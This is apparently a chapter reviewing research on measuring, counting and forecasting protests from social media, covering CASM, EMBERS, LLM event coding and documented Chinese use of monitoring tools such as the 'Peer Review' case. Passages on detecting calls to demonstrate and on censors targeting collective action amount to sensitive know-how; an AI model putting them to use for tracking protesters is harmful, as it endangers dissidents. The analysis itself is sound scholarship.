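Pera, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2023), in *Measuring Behavior Change with Observational Studies*, reviewed 148 articles that used online data to study changes in behaviour, which they define broadly enough to include feelings and opinions. Nearly 80 percent measured change in groups, so turnover in who was posting could have affected many of the results. Nearly 90 percent covered behaviour that was entirely online. Many used simple methods, with 55 articles comparing numbers without a statistical test and 53 relying at least partly on looking at charts.

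The first three designs in the table come from the review. The last two follow individual accounts.

| Design | What the researcher does | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | Compares averages from two periods | Turnover, or a trend that had already begun |
| Interrupted time series | Extends the earlier trend and measures the departure from it after an event | A sudden influx of users at the event |
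| Change-point detection | Has an algorithm search for dates when the level or trend shifts | A ban, a model update or a gap in the data |
| Panel | Follows the same accounts throughout | People who join late or fall silent |
| Panel with a comparison group | Also follows similar accounts that the event did not affect | Groups that would have diverged anyway |

Interrupted time series handles gradual trends better than a simple comparison, but Pera and colleagues found it in only four articles. None of the first three designs separates people who kept posting from newcomers unless the researcher applies it to a fixed set of accounts.

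Budak and Watts built such a panel after the fact, which is useful because nobody can recruit survey respondents before an unexpected uprising. They wanted to know whether the Gezi protests had made supporters of rival opposition parties friendlier to one another. They used old tweets to select 30,323 people who had retweeted members of parliament at least ten times before the protests and mostly favoured one party. They tracked these accounts for 17 months before the protests, two months during them and five months afterwards. They counted the 47 percent who used a Gezi hashtag as participants and used the rest as the comparison group.

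Before the protests began, participants were already more likely than non-participants to retweet the other opposition parties. During the protests, the share of their retweets of politicians that went to those parties rose from 2 to 4 percent among participants from the far-right MHP and from 6 to 12 percent among those from the pro-Kurdish BDP, and most of the increase lasted. Among participants from the CHP, the largest opposition party, the increase was small and temporary. Non-participants barely changed. Budak and Watts conclude that people did influence one another, but that much of the solidarity came from the kind of people who joined, which interviews with protesters alone would not have revealed.

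The panel misses many Gezi protesters because they had been apolitical and could not qualify for it. Opponents of the protests also used the hashtags. When the researchers read tweets by 15 government supporters who had used them, 13 of the 15 users were hostile to the protests, so the main analysis excluded government supporters.

### Protest talk around the 2019 climate strike

In *Measuring climate backlash in Twitter and Reddit archives*, Xu (2026) searched about 65 million posts on climate change for words associated with climate action and with opposition to it. One part of the study compares the 90 days before and after the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. The share of posts containing protest or strike words rose by 4.3 percentage points in Reddit submissions (posts that open a thread) and 2.4 points in comments. The table splits each rise into its sources, in rounded percentage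 points.

| Source of the change | Submissions | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Returning authors used protest words more or less often | +2.42 | +1.08 |
| Returning authors' shares of all posts changed | +0.33 | +0.03 |
| Authors seen only after the strike | +2.39 | +2.03 |
| Authors seen only before the strike | −1.31 | −0.81 |
| Posts with no author recorded | +0.48 | +0.07 |
| Total | +4.30 | +2.41 |

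Changes in returning authors' wording account for 56 percent of the rise in submissions and 45 percent of the rise in comments. The next three rows are best read together as turnover in who is posting. In the forum example, this method would attribute the whole ten-point rise to the stayers becoming a larger share of users, and none of it to the people who left.

The method also attributes more of the change to turnover than the formula given earlier. Suppose every account doubled its use of protest words after the strike, and returning authors wrote half of the posts in both periods. The method would attribute half of the rise to turnover, because the other authors appear in the data only before or only after the strike. The 45 and 56 percent figures may therefore understate how much people in general changed what they wrote.

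Returning authors were also a minority, at 14 percent of identifiable submission authors from before the strike and 32 percent of comment authors. An author who "left" may just not have mentioned the climate for three months. The Twitter archive holds 3,171,335 climate tweets from before the strike and 5,354 from after it, and only 0.21 percent of the earlier authors reappear. The largest source file ended 32 days before the strike, so these figures don't show a mass departure. Xu noticed this and drew no conclusion about who had left Twitter.

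The choice of opposition words affected the result as much as the choice of people. After the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015, the association between action words and opposition words in Reddit submissions rose by 9.3 points when the opposition list included ordinary words about cost. It fell by 0.4 points with a narrow list of phrases such as "climate hoax". Xu did not check either list against hand-labelled posts, so we can't tell from the study which result better reflects opposition.

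The study shows that protest vocabulary became more common after the strike and that both returning and new authors contributed. It can't show that support for protest grew, because a post mocking the strikers can contain the same words as one urging people to join them. The study also had no comparison group, and news coverage alone could have led people to mention the strike. It doesn't establish that climate advocacy provokes a backlash either. In the one archive that qualified for the main forecasting test, past action language did not improve predictions of opposition language.

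### Happier words and fewer calls in climate campaigns

*AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse* (Xu, 2026) examined 364,118 posts on Twitter, now X, about four recurring climate campaigns, including Earth Day and Earth Hour. A program gave each post scores from weighted word lists and counted it as expressing happiness or action if the relevant score was above zero. The scoring rules stayed the same throughout, so a model update can't have caused any trend.

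Across 19 campaign periods, the share of posts with happiness words was on average 4.9 points higher during the event than in the 30 days before it, while the share with action words was 10.8 points lower. In the 30 days after the event, the share with action words was 14.0 points below its starting level. Happiness words rose relative to action words during the event in 16 of the 19 periods, so the pattern doesn't come from one unusual year. The rise in happiness words alone is less certain. An adjusted model estimated it at 9.0 points, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 16.7, but it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold in a stricter test for small numbers of events.

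The study doesn't follow the same people over time, so a change in who was posting could explain the result, even if campaigns don't make people feel good and do less. Before Earth Day, many of the people who mention it are probably organizers asking others to join something. On the day itself, many more people may post "Happy Earth Day", which would probably count as happiness. The organizers could be as active as ever while their posts become a smaller share of the total. Xu acknowledges that the composition of campaign talk may have changed. Giving each author equal weight within a day hardly altered the happiness estimate, but this doesn't account for different people posting on different days.

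The action measure is also weak. Two AI models applied the study's codebook to 451 English posts, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.81 on happiness but only 0.34 on action. There were no human labels to show which model was more accurate. The study supports claims about the wording of posts that name a campaign, but not about the writers' happiness or what they did offline. A good next step would be to follow accounts that posted both before and during each event, and to replace the word list with hand-labelled calls to action.

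### Does online support replace offline action?

Critics of online activism call it slacktivism. They argue that signing or sharing something satisfies people's wish to help, so people do nothing more demanding. Others see online support as a first step towards offline action. Neither counts of posts nor the regional comparison of climate tweets with environmental habits can show which view is right, because keen people tend to do more both online and offline.

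The best evidence for substitution comes from experiments. Schumann and Klein (2015) found that taking action online made people less willing to act offline for the same cause, because they felt they had already made a satisfactory contribution. Wilkins, Livingstone and Levine (2019), in *All click, no action?*, found something similar when they showed 143 participants the website of a fictional campaign against domestic violence. Participants could share an article from the site, and 36 did. All 143 could then sign a petition, or sign up to join a demonstration or write to their member of parliament. The odds of doing at least one of these were 59 percent lower among those who had shared the article.

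Participants chose whether to share, so the two groups may have differed from the start. One would expect the sharers to be keener, which makes their lower rate of further action more striking. But some people may dislike posting about politics under their own name and prefer to sign a petition. In that case, the result reflects a choice between two small acts, sharing and signing, and is weak evidence about marching.

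The same experiment also provides evidence for the other side. The researchers told a random half of the participants that sharing had a large effect and the other half that it had a small one. A week later, they asked which of 33 online and offline actions each participant had taken for any cause. Among people who were already active online and had been told that sharing had a large effect, those who had shared reported taking about 17 percent of the actions, compared with 6 percent for those who had not shared. Wilkins and colleagues attribute part of this difference to a stronger belief that one's own contribution matters.

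This second result is fragile because only 17 of the people who shared heard that it was effective, and even fewer of those had been very active beforehand. "Very active" meant spending about 13 minutes a week on campaign websites and campaign-related social media.

Surveys often find that online and offline participation go together. *Casual Social Media Use among the Youth* (2023) reports that casual use had no direct effect on young people's offline political activity but had an indirect one through online participation. It concludes that online participation leads to offline activity and not the reverse, but this requires ruling out other causes, such as an interest in politics that drives both. In *Bowling Online* (2026), 42 of 348 participants (12 percent) had followed up online civic activity with something offline. That figure doesn't settle whether online activity leads to offline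 activity, since nobody knows how many of the 348 would have acted offline anyway.

On current evidence, a small online act can replace another small act for the same cause in the short term. The evidence for a longer-term benefit is weaker. We can't infer much about protest turnout from either result. A campaign with a large mailing list could test the effect on turnout by inviting a random half of its members to share a post and then recording who attends the march. It would need about 11,000 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a fall in attendance from 2 to 1.5 percent.

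## Counting and forecasting protests

A post can show that a protest took place even if it is little help in predicting turnout at the next one. Counting protests requires only one reliable report of each, which a passer-by can supply as well as a participant. Forecasting is harder because the evidence has to appear before the event, and people who receive the forecast may act on it.

### A list of protests from Weibo

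Zhang and Pan built CASM ("collective action from social media") for China, where newspapers report few protests. Their definition of an event requires a public setting, at least three people, and a contentious claim on political or economic power-holders whose outcome affects at least one of the people making it. Strikes and sit-ins qualify, but fundraisers, online campaigns and joint lawsuits do not.

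Because protest posts are rare on Weibo, Zhang and Pan started from a list of 67,502 protests that two activists, Lu Yuyu and Li Tingyu, had compiled from social media before the government detained them in 2016. They took the 50 most frequent words in the listed posts, such as "protest", "wage arrears" and "forced demolition", and collected 9.5 million Weibo posts from 2010 to mid-2017 containing at least one of them. Zhang and Pan report in their appendix that at least one of these words appears in 86 percent of the activists' posts overall but only 67 percent of those from 2013. The words come mostly from posts from 2015 and 2016, so the search may miss more of the earlier protests.

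Two neural networks, one for text and one for images, then scored each post, and a formula combined their scores. These networks are older and more specialized than today's language models. In the first stage, they learned to tell the activists' posts from other posts. F1 was 0.96 on held-back training data but only 0.69 on 10,000 newly labelled posts. Many of the errors were complaints about demolished houses or unpaid wages that mentioned no gathering. On the four-level scale of participation, these posts named a problem, but the classifier labelled them as reporting an action.

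For the second stage, assistants labelled 40,505 posts that the first text network had scored highly. Three quarters were not about a protest, which made them useful examples of what to reject. Zhang and Pan also excluded government accounts, which often advertised how officials had settled a dispute. Together, these changes raised precision from 0.66 to 0.79 and recall from 0.73 to 0.90.

The classifier's precision may be lower across the whole collection than in the test sample. The sample contained 200 posts for each keyword, so rare keywords counted as much as common ones, and 7 percent of its posts were about protests. The classifier kept 508,707 of the collection's 9.5 million posts, or 5.4 percent. If its error rates were the same as in the sample, only about 4 percent of the collection was about protests, and precision was about 0.68. The recall of 0.90 applies only to posts that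 contain a keyword.

To turn posts into events, Zhang and Pan dropped those they could not locate and treated all remaining posts from one county on one day as a single event. If a post named only a prefecture, the next larger unit, they grouped it by prefecture. This left 273,950 posts and 136,330 events, about two posts per event. The rule merges separate protests in the same county on the same day, and it counts a protest twice if people post about it on two days.

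Grouping posts into events can also make the list of events less accurate than the posts themselves. Posts about a real protest tend to share a date and place, so they merge, while a complaint mistaken for a protest report often becomes a separate event. Suppose 80 correct posts describe 30 protests, and 20 incorrect posts are scattered across the country. The list then has 50 events, and 40 percent of them are false, compared with 20 percent of the posts. Requiring at least two posts per event would remove many of the false events, but it would also remove small protests that only one person reported.

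### What censorship removes

In January 2018, Zhang and Pan collected 121,088 posts that matched keywords as they appeared, before censors could delete them, and later checked which had been deleted. The classifier found 1,570 protest posts with a known location. Censors removed 127 of them (8.1 percent). Without those 127 posts, the list would have missed 67 of its 971 events (6.9 percent).

Such a small loss is plausible because Chinese censors concentrate on sudden bursts of discussion, and most local protests don't cause them. Even during a burst, a few posts often escape deletion, and one post is enough to put a protest on the list. Censorship would distort a count of posts per protest more, since censors delete most heavily where discussion is greatest. But the test covers a single month and can't measure self-censorship.

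The regional gaps are more serious. CASM has no events in some prefectures of Tibet, Xinjiang and Sichuan over seven and a half years, but a lack of protests in Weibo data is not evidence that a region was calm. In the first half of 2016, ethnic and religious protests made up 0.45 percent of the CASM events whose issue the researchers could identify, compared with 40 percent in GDELT, an automated database of world news. GDELT had only about 299 protests in China, but these shares imply that roughly 120 of them concerned ethnicity or religion, compared with fewer than 50 of CASM's 10,499. The GDELT estimate is rough because it is based on 27 protests confirmed by hand.

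### Comparison with the news

Zhang and Pan compared CASM with five other lists for the same six months.

| List | Where its reports come from | Protests, January–June 2016 | Share also in CASM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASM | Weibo | 10,499 | – |
| Activists' list | Several Chinese platforms | 11,085 | 65% |
| China Labour Bulletin | Social media and the activists' list | 1,455 | 75% |
| GDELT | World news | 299 | 56% |
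| WiseNews | Chinese-language newspapers | 276 | 88% |
| ICEWS | World news | 25 | 52% or 72% |

The two figures for ICEWS, a database from a US defence research programme, come from the article and its appendix. The appendix gives the count as 18 of 25 events. CASM's overlap with the activists' list isn't an independent check, because the classifier was trained on that list and both draw on Weibo. The protests CASM missed are more informative. It missed about 16 percent of the activists' protests because the posts contained none of the 50 keywords, and about 10 percent because the posts were no longer on Weibo.

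GDELT originally contained 10,620 protest records for China in this period, almost the same number as CASM, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't support the accuracy of either database. Removing duplicates and records with wrong locations left 2,214. Coders checked 200 of these and found only 27 that described a protest meeting the definition. Many of the others were about protests abroad or the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square.

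None of these lists is complete. CASM averages about 18,000 events a year. *Selection and Description Bias in Protest Reporting by Government and News Media* (Zhang, Lu and Bai, 2023) cites an official count of 87,000 "mass incidents" in 2005 and a widely used estimate of 180,000 for 2010. The official definition may differ from CASM's, but the gap is large.

Zhang, Lu and Bai also found that news media accounts on Weibo covered 6.3 percent of the CASM events that private users had posted about, and government accounts covered 0.4 percent. The media favoured protests by underprivileged groups and tended to avoid those aimed at the government. Government accounts avoided violent protests and those by veterans or the urban middle class. A list compiled from the news accounts would therefore miss most of these protests and make Chinese protesters look less critical of their government than they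 are. But the comparison includes only protests that private users reported, so it can't show how many protests only journalists covered.

### How protests spread between cities

Treating protests as separate events can hide how one influences another. Qin, Strömberg and Wu estimated how much Weibo helped protests spread in *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024). They took 1,172 protests between July 2006 and December 2013 from reports by the broadcaster Radio Free Asia. They measured how closely Weibo connected two cities by counting reposts between them on subjects other than protests and strikes.

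Cities with many such links may also have similar industries or exchange many phone calls, so they might protest at the same time anyway. Qin and colleagues therefore measured how protests spread between the same cities before Weibo opened in August 2009 and allowed for that pattern in the later data. They estimate that, because of Weibo, a protest in one city raised the probability of a protest elsewhere within two days by 34 percent relative to its average level. For strikes, the figure was 21 percent. By 2013, the largest waves of protest in a single week reached cities with nearly 15 percent of China's population, compared with an estimated 6 percent without Weibo.

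Social media could also have made protests easier for Radio Free Asia to discover, which would make them appear to spread faster. Qin and colleagues report that their results hold when they account for this. However, the Radio Free Asia list is much shorter than CASM's, and small local disputes may spread differently from the protests on it.

Weibo had this effect even though censorship left almost no posts giving a time and place to meet. Most posts about protests described the causes and expressed anger or sympathy. A classifier for calls to action would have found very few, and an analyst relying on it might have concluded that Weibo played no part in mobilization. News of a protest may encourage people elsewhere by suggesting that the authorities are tolerating protest for the moment, or it may simply make them angry.

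### EMBERS and how its forecasts were scored

In the early 2010s, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded attempts to forecast protests and other events from public data. One result was EMBERS, a system that a group of universities and companies ran for ten Latin American countries from November 2012. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014) report in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* that it emailed about 40 warnings a day. Each gave a date, a place (down to the city where possible), the group expected to protest, the reason, whether violence was likely, and a probability.

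Five models produced the warnings:

- The planned-protest model searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for announcements. In text, it looked for phrases such as "plan to strike" with a future date in the same sentence, and it ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.
- A statistical model combined counts of protest words with exchange rates, use of the anonymity network Tor, and records from GDELT and ICEWS.
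- A third model began with a few words such as "protest" and added new search terms from the tweets it found. In 2014 it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper in Venezuela.
- A fourth tracked how topics passed between Twitter users.
- A baseline model assumed that recent patterns would recur, such as the same group protesting in the same city on the same weekday.

Another program then removed duplicates, filled in missing details with the most common values and suppressed weak warnings.

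Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit contractor, compiled a monthly list of protests from newspapers. A warning could match a protest if the country was right, the dates were no more than seven days apart, and EMBERS had sent the warning before the newspaper report appeared. Each possible pair received a quality score out of 4, with up to one point each for date, location, type of event and group. An algorithm then paired warnings with protests to get the highest total score. Precision was the share of warnings with a match, and recall was the share of protests with a match.

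The table gives IARPA's targets and the results, from Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*.

| Measure | Month 12: target / result | Month 24: target / result | Month 36: target / result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.50 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Lead time (days) | 1 / 3.89 | 3 / 7.54 | 7 / 9.76 |
| Quality (0–4) | 3.0 / 2.57 | 3.25 / 3.1 | 3.5 / 3.4 |

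These are good results for forecasts sent in advance and scored by outsiders, but the scoring rules were generous. Lead time is measured from the warning to the newspaper report, so a warning sent on the morning of a march has a lead time of one day if the report appears the next morning. The seven-day margin also makes matches easy in countries with frequent protests. If there is a protest every day, any date a forecaster picks is within seven days of 15 protests. Each protest can match only one warning, which limits the benefit of guessing, but many guesses would still succeed.

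Ramakrishnan and colleagues also compared EMBERS with a simple model that issued warnings based on the protest rate over the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality, and about 1.0 higher when a match had to be within 300 km. The larger gap under the stricter rule suggests that EMBERS's main advantage was in predicting where protests would occur.

### Announced and unannounced protests

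If organizers publish the time and place of a march, a program only has to find and read the announcement, which is a detection task. The main remaining uncertainties are whether the march will go ahead and how many people will come. Predicting a protest that nobody has announced requires evidence that people are about to act.

EMBERS relied heavily on detection. During Brazil's protests of June 2013, about 68 percent of its warnings came from the planned-protest model. Warning quality fell as lead time increased, but rose again at the longest lead times because Facebook event pages gave exact details well in advance. Two of its failures involved recognizing dates. It underestimated the protests in Mexico on 1 December 2014 partly because it couldn't interpret the date in the hashtag "#1Dmx". In March 2015 it missed a sharp rise in protests in Brazil after the team had adapted its date-recognition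 rules from Spanish to Portuguese.

EMBERS also missed the start of the 2013 protests in Brazil, which followed a rise in bus fares, although it forecast their later growth. Muthiah and colleagues say it is hard to tell which events will trigger spontaneous protests, since most fare rises and police abuses don't bring crowds into the streets. They found that EMBERS consistently forecast unusual surges better than the simple model. But a surge can last for weeks, and once it has begun, organizers are probably announcing the next marches.

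Social media helped EMBERS forecast more protests but reduced its lead time. When EMBERS used only social media, its lead time was 55 percent shorter than when it used all sources. Without social media, its lead time was 30 percent longer, but its recall was 33 percent lower. Muthiah and colleagues explain that calls to protest often appeared in traditional media, while social media was full of daily chatter.

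Studies of past events can easily blur the distinction between counting and forecasting protests. Bahrami, Findik and colleagues (2018), in *Twitter Reveals*, report an average accuracy of over 75 percent in predicting which US states would have protests on each day after Donald Trump's election in November 2016. But they collected tweets with the hashtag #NotMyPresident after the protests, when they already knew it had become the rallying call, which a forecaster on election day would not have known. Even explicit announcements were imperfect evidence. In Maryland, tweets most often mentioned 15 and 16 November, when there was no protest, and mentioned 14 November, when there was one, less often.

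Bahrami and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75 percent of legal protests are planned and announced in advance. If that share held for the protests on MITRE's list, a program that found every announcement and predicted nothing else would have a recall of about 0.75, close to EMBERS's 0.79 after three years. Forecasters should therefore report recall separately for announced and unannounced protests.

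With some tools, people still do the forecasting. *Filtering Tweets for Social Unrest* (Mishler, Wonus and colleagues, 2017) trained a classifier to select Arabic tweets for analysts to read and reached an F1 of 0.88. But 62 percent of the labelled tweets were relevant, so flagging every tweet would already have given an F1 of 0.77.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A protest forecast can affect the protest it predicts. Muthiah and colleagues point out that if a government responds to a grievance in time, the protesters may cancel the event or fewer of them may come. The warning then counts as a false alarm even though it was right when EMBERS sent it.

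Suppose that 80 of 100 warnings would come true if nobody saw them. If officials respond to 40 of those 80 and prevent 20 of the protests, precision falls from 0.80 to 0.60. A model trained on these outcomes would underestimate how well the warning signs predict protests.

A forecast can also make a protest more likely. People who read that a large march is coming may decide to join, and if the forecast prompts a heavy police response, that response may bring out more people than the original cause. In Mexico in 2014, police fired on student protesters, killing about three, and 43 students went missing. Nationwide protests followed in the next few months. No forecast caused this, but it shows that a police response to a small protest can lead to much larger ones.

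A team can measure accuracy fairly by keeping a random share of its forecasts sealed until their dates have passed. The sealed forecasts show how often the system is right when nobody acts on it, and comparing them with the released ones shows whether release makes protests more or less common. A team that can't do this should at least record what recipients did with each forecast.

### Language models as event coders

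A language model can identify the time and place a text gives for a future event, which was the hardest step in EMBERS. The remaining difficulty is applying a codebook consistently.

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four open-weight models on sorting 1,033 examples into 15 categories. Under the coding scheme they used, an announced hunger strike is a threat, one under way is a protest and one that has ended is a concession. Given only the category names, the models had an average macro F1 of 0.46. With definitions, worked examples and rules for difficult cases, this rose to 0.63. An older system designed for this scheme scored 0.82.

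Reversing the order of the codebook's entries also changed 21 percent of the models' answers, although overall accuracy stayed almost the same (0.619 and 0.625). Measuring accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem, but a count of protests in a particular city or month could change. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Researchers can test a larger model by shuffling the codebook's entries and counting how many labels change.

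*Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) found a similar limit when it compared GPT-4's coding of *New York Times* articles with a human-coded database of American protests. GPT-4's performance fell as the tasks became more complex, from deciding whether an article was about a protest to identifying the protest's size, aims, tactics and organizations. A model might therefore be good enough to count protests but not to identify who organized them.

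Testing a model on summaries can make event coding look easier than it is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses 100 summaries of political violence in Pakistan, which the original human coders wrote from newspaper reports. Those coders had already picked out the event and its main details, so a model that does well on the summaries might do worse on the articles. The data also contain only one human label per event, so they can't be used to measure how often two people would disagree.

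### Forecasts of unrest in 2025 and 2026

A language model tested on events from before its training ended may have already learned the outcomes. EMBERS avoided this risk by sending its forecasts before the events happened. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) distinguishes between forecasts based only on what a model learned in training and those that also use retrieved information about the conflict. For both kinds, the safest test uses events that happened after training ended.

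Forecast accuracy also has to be judged against the base rate. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) includes the task of predicting whether deaths in an armed conflict will exceed 130 percent of their recent level within two weeks. That happened in 21 percent of its 310 test cases, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right 79 percent of the time. Armed conflict also differs from protest in that armed groups seldom announce their plans publicly.

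Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, forecast an outcome closer to protest, roadblocks on Bolivia's main highways. They used small pre-trained language models to turn 386,884 news items into numbers, giving more weight to headlines that reported or announced a roadblock, and combined these with weekly and yearly patterns. For each day from August 2021 to June 2026, the system used only earlier information to forecast whether a roadblock would occur on each of the next seven days.

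The researchers scored the forecasts with AUC and the Brier score. AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen day with a roadblock than to a randomly chosen day without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and lower is better. The table gives results for next-day forecasts.

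| Method | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| News and seasonal patterns | 0.677 | 0.220 |
| Statistical model of past roadblocks only | 0.704 | 0.223 |

Adding the news cut the seasonal model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.220. But roadblocks occurred on about 40 percent of days, and forecasting a 40 percent chance every day would score about 0.24. The seasonal model was worse than this constant forecast, and the model with news added was only about 8 percent better. Forecasts that used news without seasonal patterns had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.51 at most of the seven horizons, about the same as guessing.

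At the threshold with the best F1, the full system predicted 78 percent of next-day roadblocks with a precision of 51 percent, for an F1 of 0.62. Predicting a roadblock every day would give an F1 of about 0.57. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti chose the threshold on the test days themselves, so the true advantage may be smaller. A stricter threshold raised precision to 66 percent but predicted only 20 percent of roadblocks. A haulage company might still find the stricter threshold useful for deciding when to reroute an expensive load.

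The model without any news predicted next-day roadblocks well because roadblocks often last several days. Some of the apparent forecasting skill therefore comes from detecting roadblocks already in place. A harder test would count only days on which a new roadblock begins and separate roadblocks that a union had announced from unannounced ones.

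## Judging the risk of repression: documented use in China and Russia

The tools political scientists use to count protests could also help security services stop them. It is hard to establish how often this happens, because much of the public evidence consists of sales pitches, leaked files and conversations with chatbots. Some of it shows that officials wanted a system, but much less shows that a system led to anyone's arrest.

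### Grading a case

| Grade | What the evidence shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed capability | Someone describes or plans a system | Whether it exists and works |
| Purchase | An agency has ordered or paid for it | Whether anyone uses it |
| Deployment | Officials use its output in their work | Whether it affects anyone |
| Traced consequence | Officials acted against a particular person because of its output | How many others it affected |

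These grades describe what the evidence shows. The reliability of the source is a separate matter, since a salesman may boast of an arrest that never happened. One case can also have several grades. For example, an agency may demonstrably run fake accounts but only claim to monitor its critics with AI.

It is hard to prove that monitoring led to a particular act of repression. If police arrest someone a week after a monitoring report names them, the report may have led to the arrest, but an informer or a complaint from a neighbour could also explain it. A case file that cites the report would be stronger evidence.

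The language model's contribution also matters, because much monitoring relies on keywords and human readers. The Washington Times (2025) describes leaked files from TopSec, a Chinese security company whose tools searched web content for sensitive words. Analysts at the American firm SentinelOne linked this to a project they believed was for China's Ministry of Public Security. This is fairly good evidence of monitoring, but it provides no evidence about language models. Someone deciding whether to release a classifier has to judge what it would add to the methods police already have.

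### What Chinese censors delete

In 2013, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites. They downloaded posts soon after publication, later found that about 13 percent had disappeared, and compared deletions across 85 topics. Posts that harshly criticized the government were no more likely to disappear than others, but deletions rose when a burst of discussion concerned an event with "collective action potential". Such events involved offline protests or crowds, people who had organized them before, or nationalist feeling that had led to protests in the past.

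In 2014 they published an experiment in which they opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted their own posts. Posts about collective action events were again more likely to disappear, whether they supported or opposed the government. The researchers also set up a social media site in China to learn how the censorship software worked, and found that sites could hold posts containing certain keywords until a person reviewed them.

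A program that detects sudden bursts of discussion would be closer to what the censors seemed to be doing than a classifier for calls to action. King, Pan and Roberts sorted posts by the event they discussed, so they put a post praising the police response to a riot in the same group as a post urging people to join the riot. A classifier for calls to action would miss the first post.

Later work has challenged the claim that censors tolerate criticism. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that some of the surviving criticism was feedback the government had asked for in public consultations, and they found less tolerance once they excluded it. The posts behind the original claim also date from 2011, before Xi Jinping took power. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes how platforms suppressed talk of living to 150 after microphones caught Xi discussing longevity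 with Vladimir Putin in September 2025. A WeChat user found that even a private joke about it never reached his colleague. Nobody was organizing a protest, so a rule aimed only at collective action doesn't explain this episode, though a single episode can't show how often censors remove criticism.

Companies' own staff do much of the censorship, so deletions partly reflect the companies' guesses about what will get them into trouble. The studies are good evidence of deployment and its effects on posts, but they don't show what happened to the writers.

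### A market for watching public opinion

*China's AI Content Dragnet* (China Media Project, 2025) traces China's public opinion monitoring industry to a 2007 scandal. Parents searching for missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that held more than 400 people in slave-like conditions, and outrage spread online faster than officials could contain it. State media, companies and universities then began selling reports on complaints that might grow. By 2013, local governments made up 57 percent of the clients. Zhu Huaxin, who directed the monitoring centre of the *People's Daily* website, defended the work as a way to understand social conditions and compared his analysts to weather forecasters.

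The industry has continued to grow. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) uses procurement records and leaked company papers to trace the company GoLaxy's ties to the party, the military and intelligence units. Procurement records are good evidence of a purchase, but a contract for "public opinion" services is not in itself evidence of AI, because the records also show that governments were paying for this kind of monitoring long before language models could do it.

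### Peer Review

The case closest to mobilization measurement is one that OpenAI named "Peer Review". In February 2025, the company announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), the users wrote in Chinese, were active during mainland business hours, and seemed to type their prompts by hand.

They used ChatGPT to research politicians and think tanks and to translate screenshots, including some of announcements of protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities. They also used it to generate comments about Chinese dissident groups, sometimes in the persona of an English speaker called "Thompson", but OpenAI did not find these comments online.

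The users also wrote and edited sales material for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to this material, the assistant would read posts and comments on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and pick out discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. It would then pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that this information had already gone to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in countries including the United States, Germany and Britain.

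One user had ChatGPT debug code that appeared to belong to the assistant, but ChatGPT did not run the assistant itself. The code most often specified Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, for the analysis, and called it through Ollama, a program for running such models on one's own computer. OpenAI could not verify the product descriptions or tell whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code.

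The tool's capability and the delivery of its reports to embassies are therefore only claims. The code is stronger evidence than a brochure would be, since somebody was evidently trying to make the tool work. But a seller has good reason to tell buyers that embassies already use the product. Press coverage was less careful. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*, says a "Chinese security operation" built the tool, whereas OpenAI's account ties the users to China but not to a particular agency.

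Such a tool might miss many calls to action, since Llama 3 8B, the previous version of its model, missed about half of them in Pera and Aiello's zero-shot test. But organizers abroad usually want their announcements to spread, so several posts will often mention the same march. The tool has to find only one of them, and an operator can discard the false alarms. Mediocre accuracy would therefore be enough to learn about planned demonstrations, though not to judge which individuals will attend.

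### OpenAI's later cases

OpenAI has since described several similar cases. The table draws on OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026).

| Published | What users asked ChatGPT to do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Draft plans and publicity for a "probe" that would scan six Western platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content | Claimed capability |
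| October 2025 | Write a proposal for a system comparing transport bookings with police records, to warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs | Claimed capability |
| October 2025 | Find the organizers of a petition in Mongolia and the funders of an X account critical of China | Attempted profiling, which returned only public information |
| February 2026 | Edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics | Deployment for harassment, claimed capability for AI monitoring |
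| June 2026 | Assess risks from protests and petitioning, and design a system to watch "key persons" | Direct use of a model by unidentified users, claimed capability for the system |

The user who described the "probe" said it was for a government client, but OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had used it. The Uyghur proposal was to track Uyghurs through travel records, without reading their posts.

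The February 2026 case has the best outside support. OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Some of the claims matched what investigators found online. For example, the user described spreading false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and the American broadcaster Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023. The user also described fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names, and OpenAI found five that appeared to impersonate the critic Hui Bo, all created on the same day.

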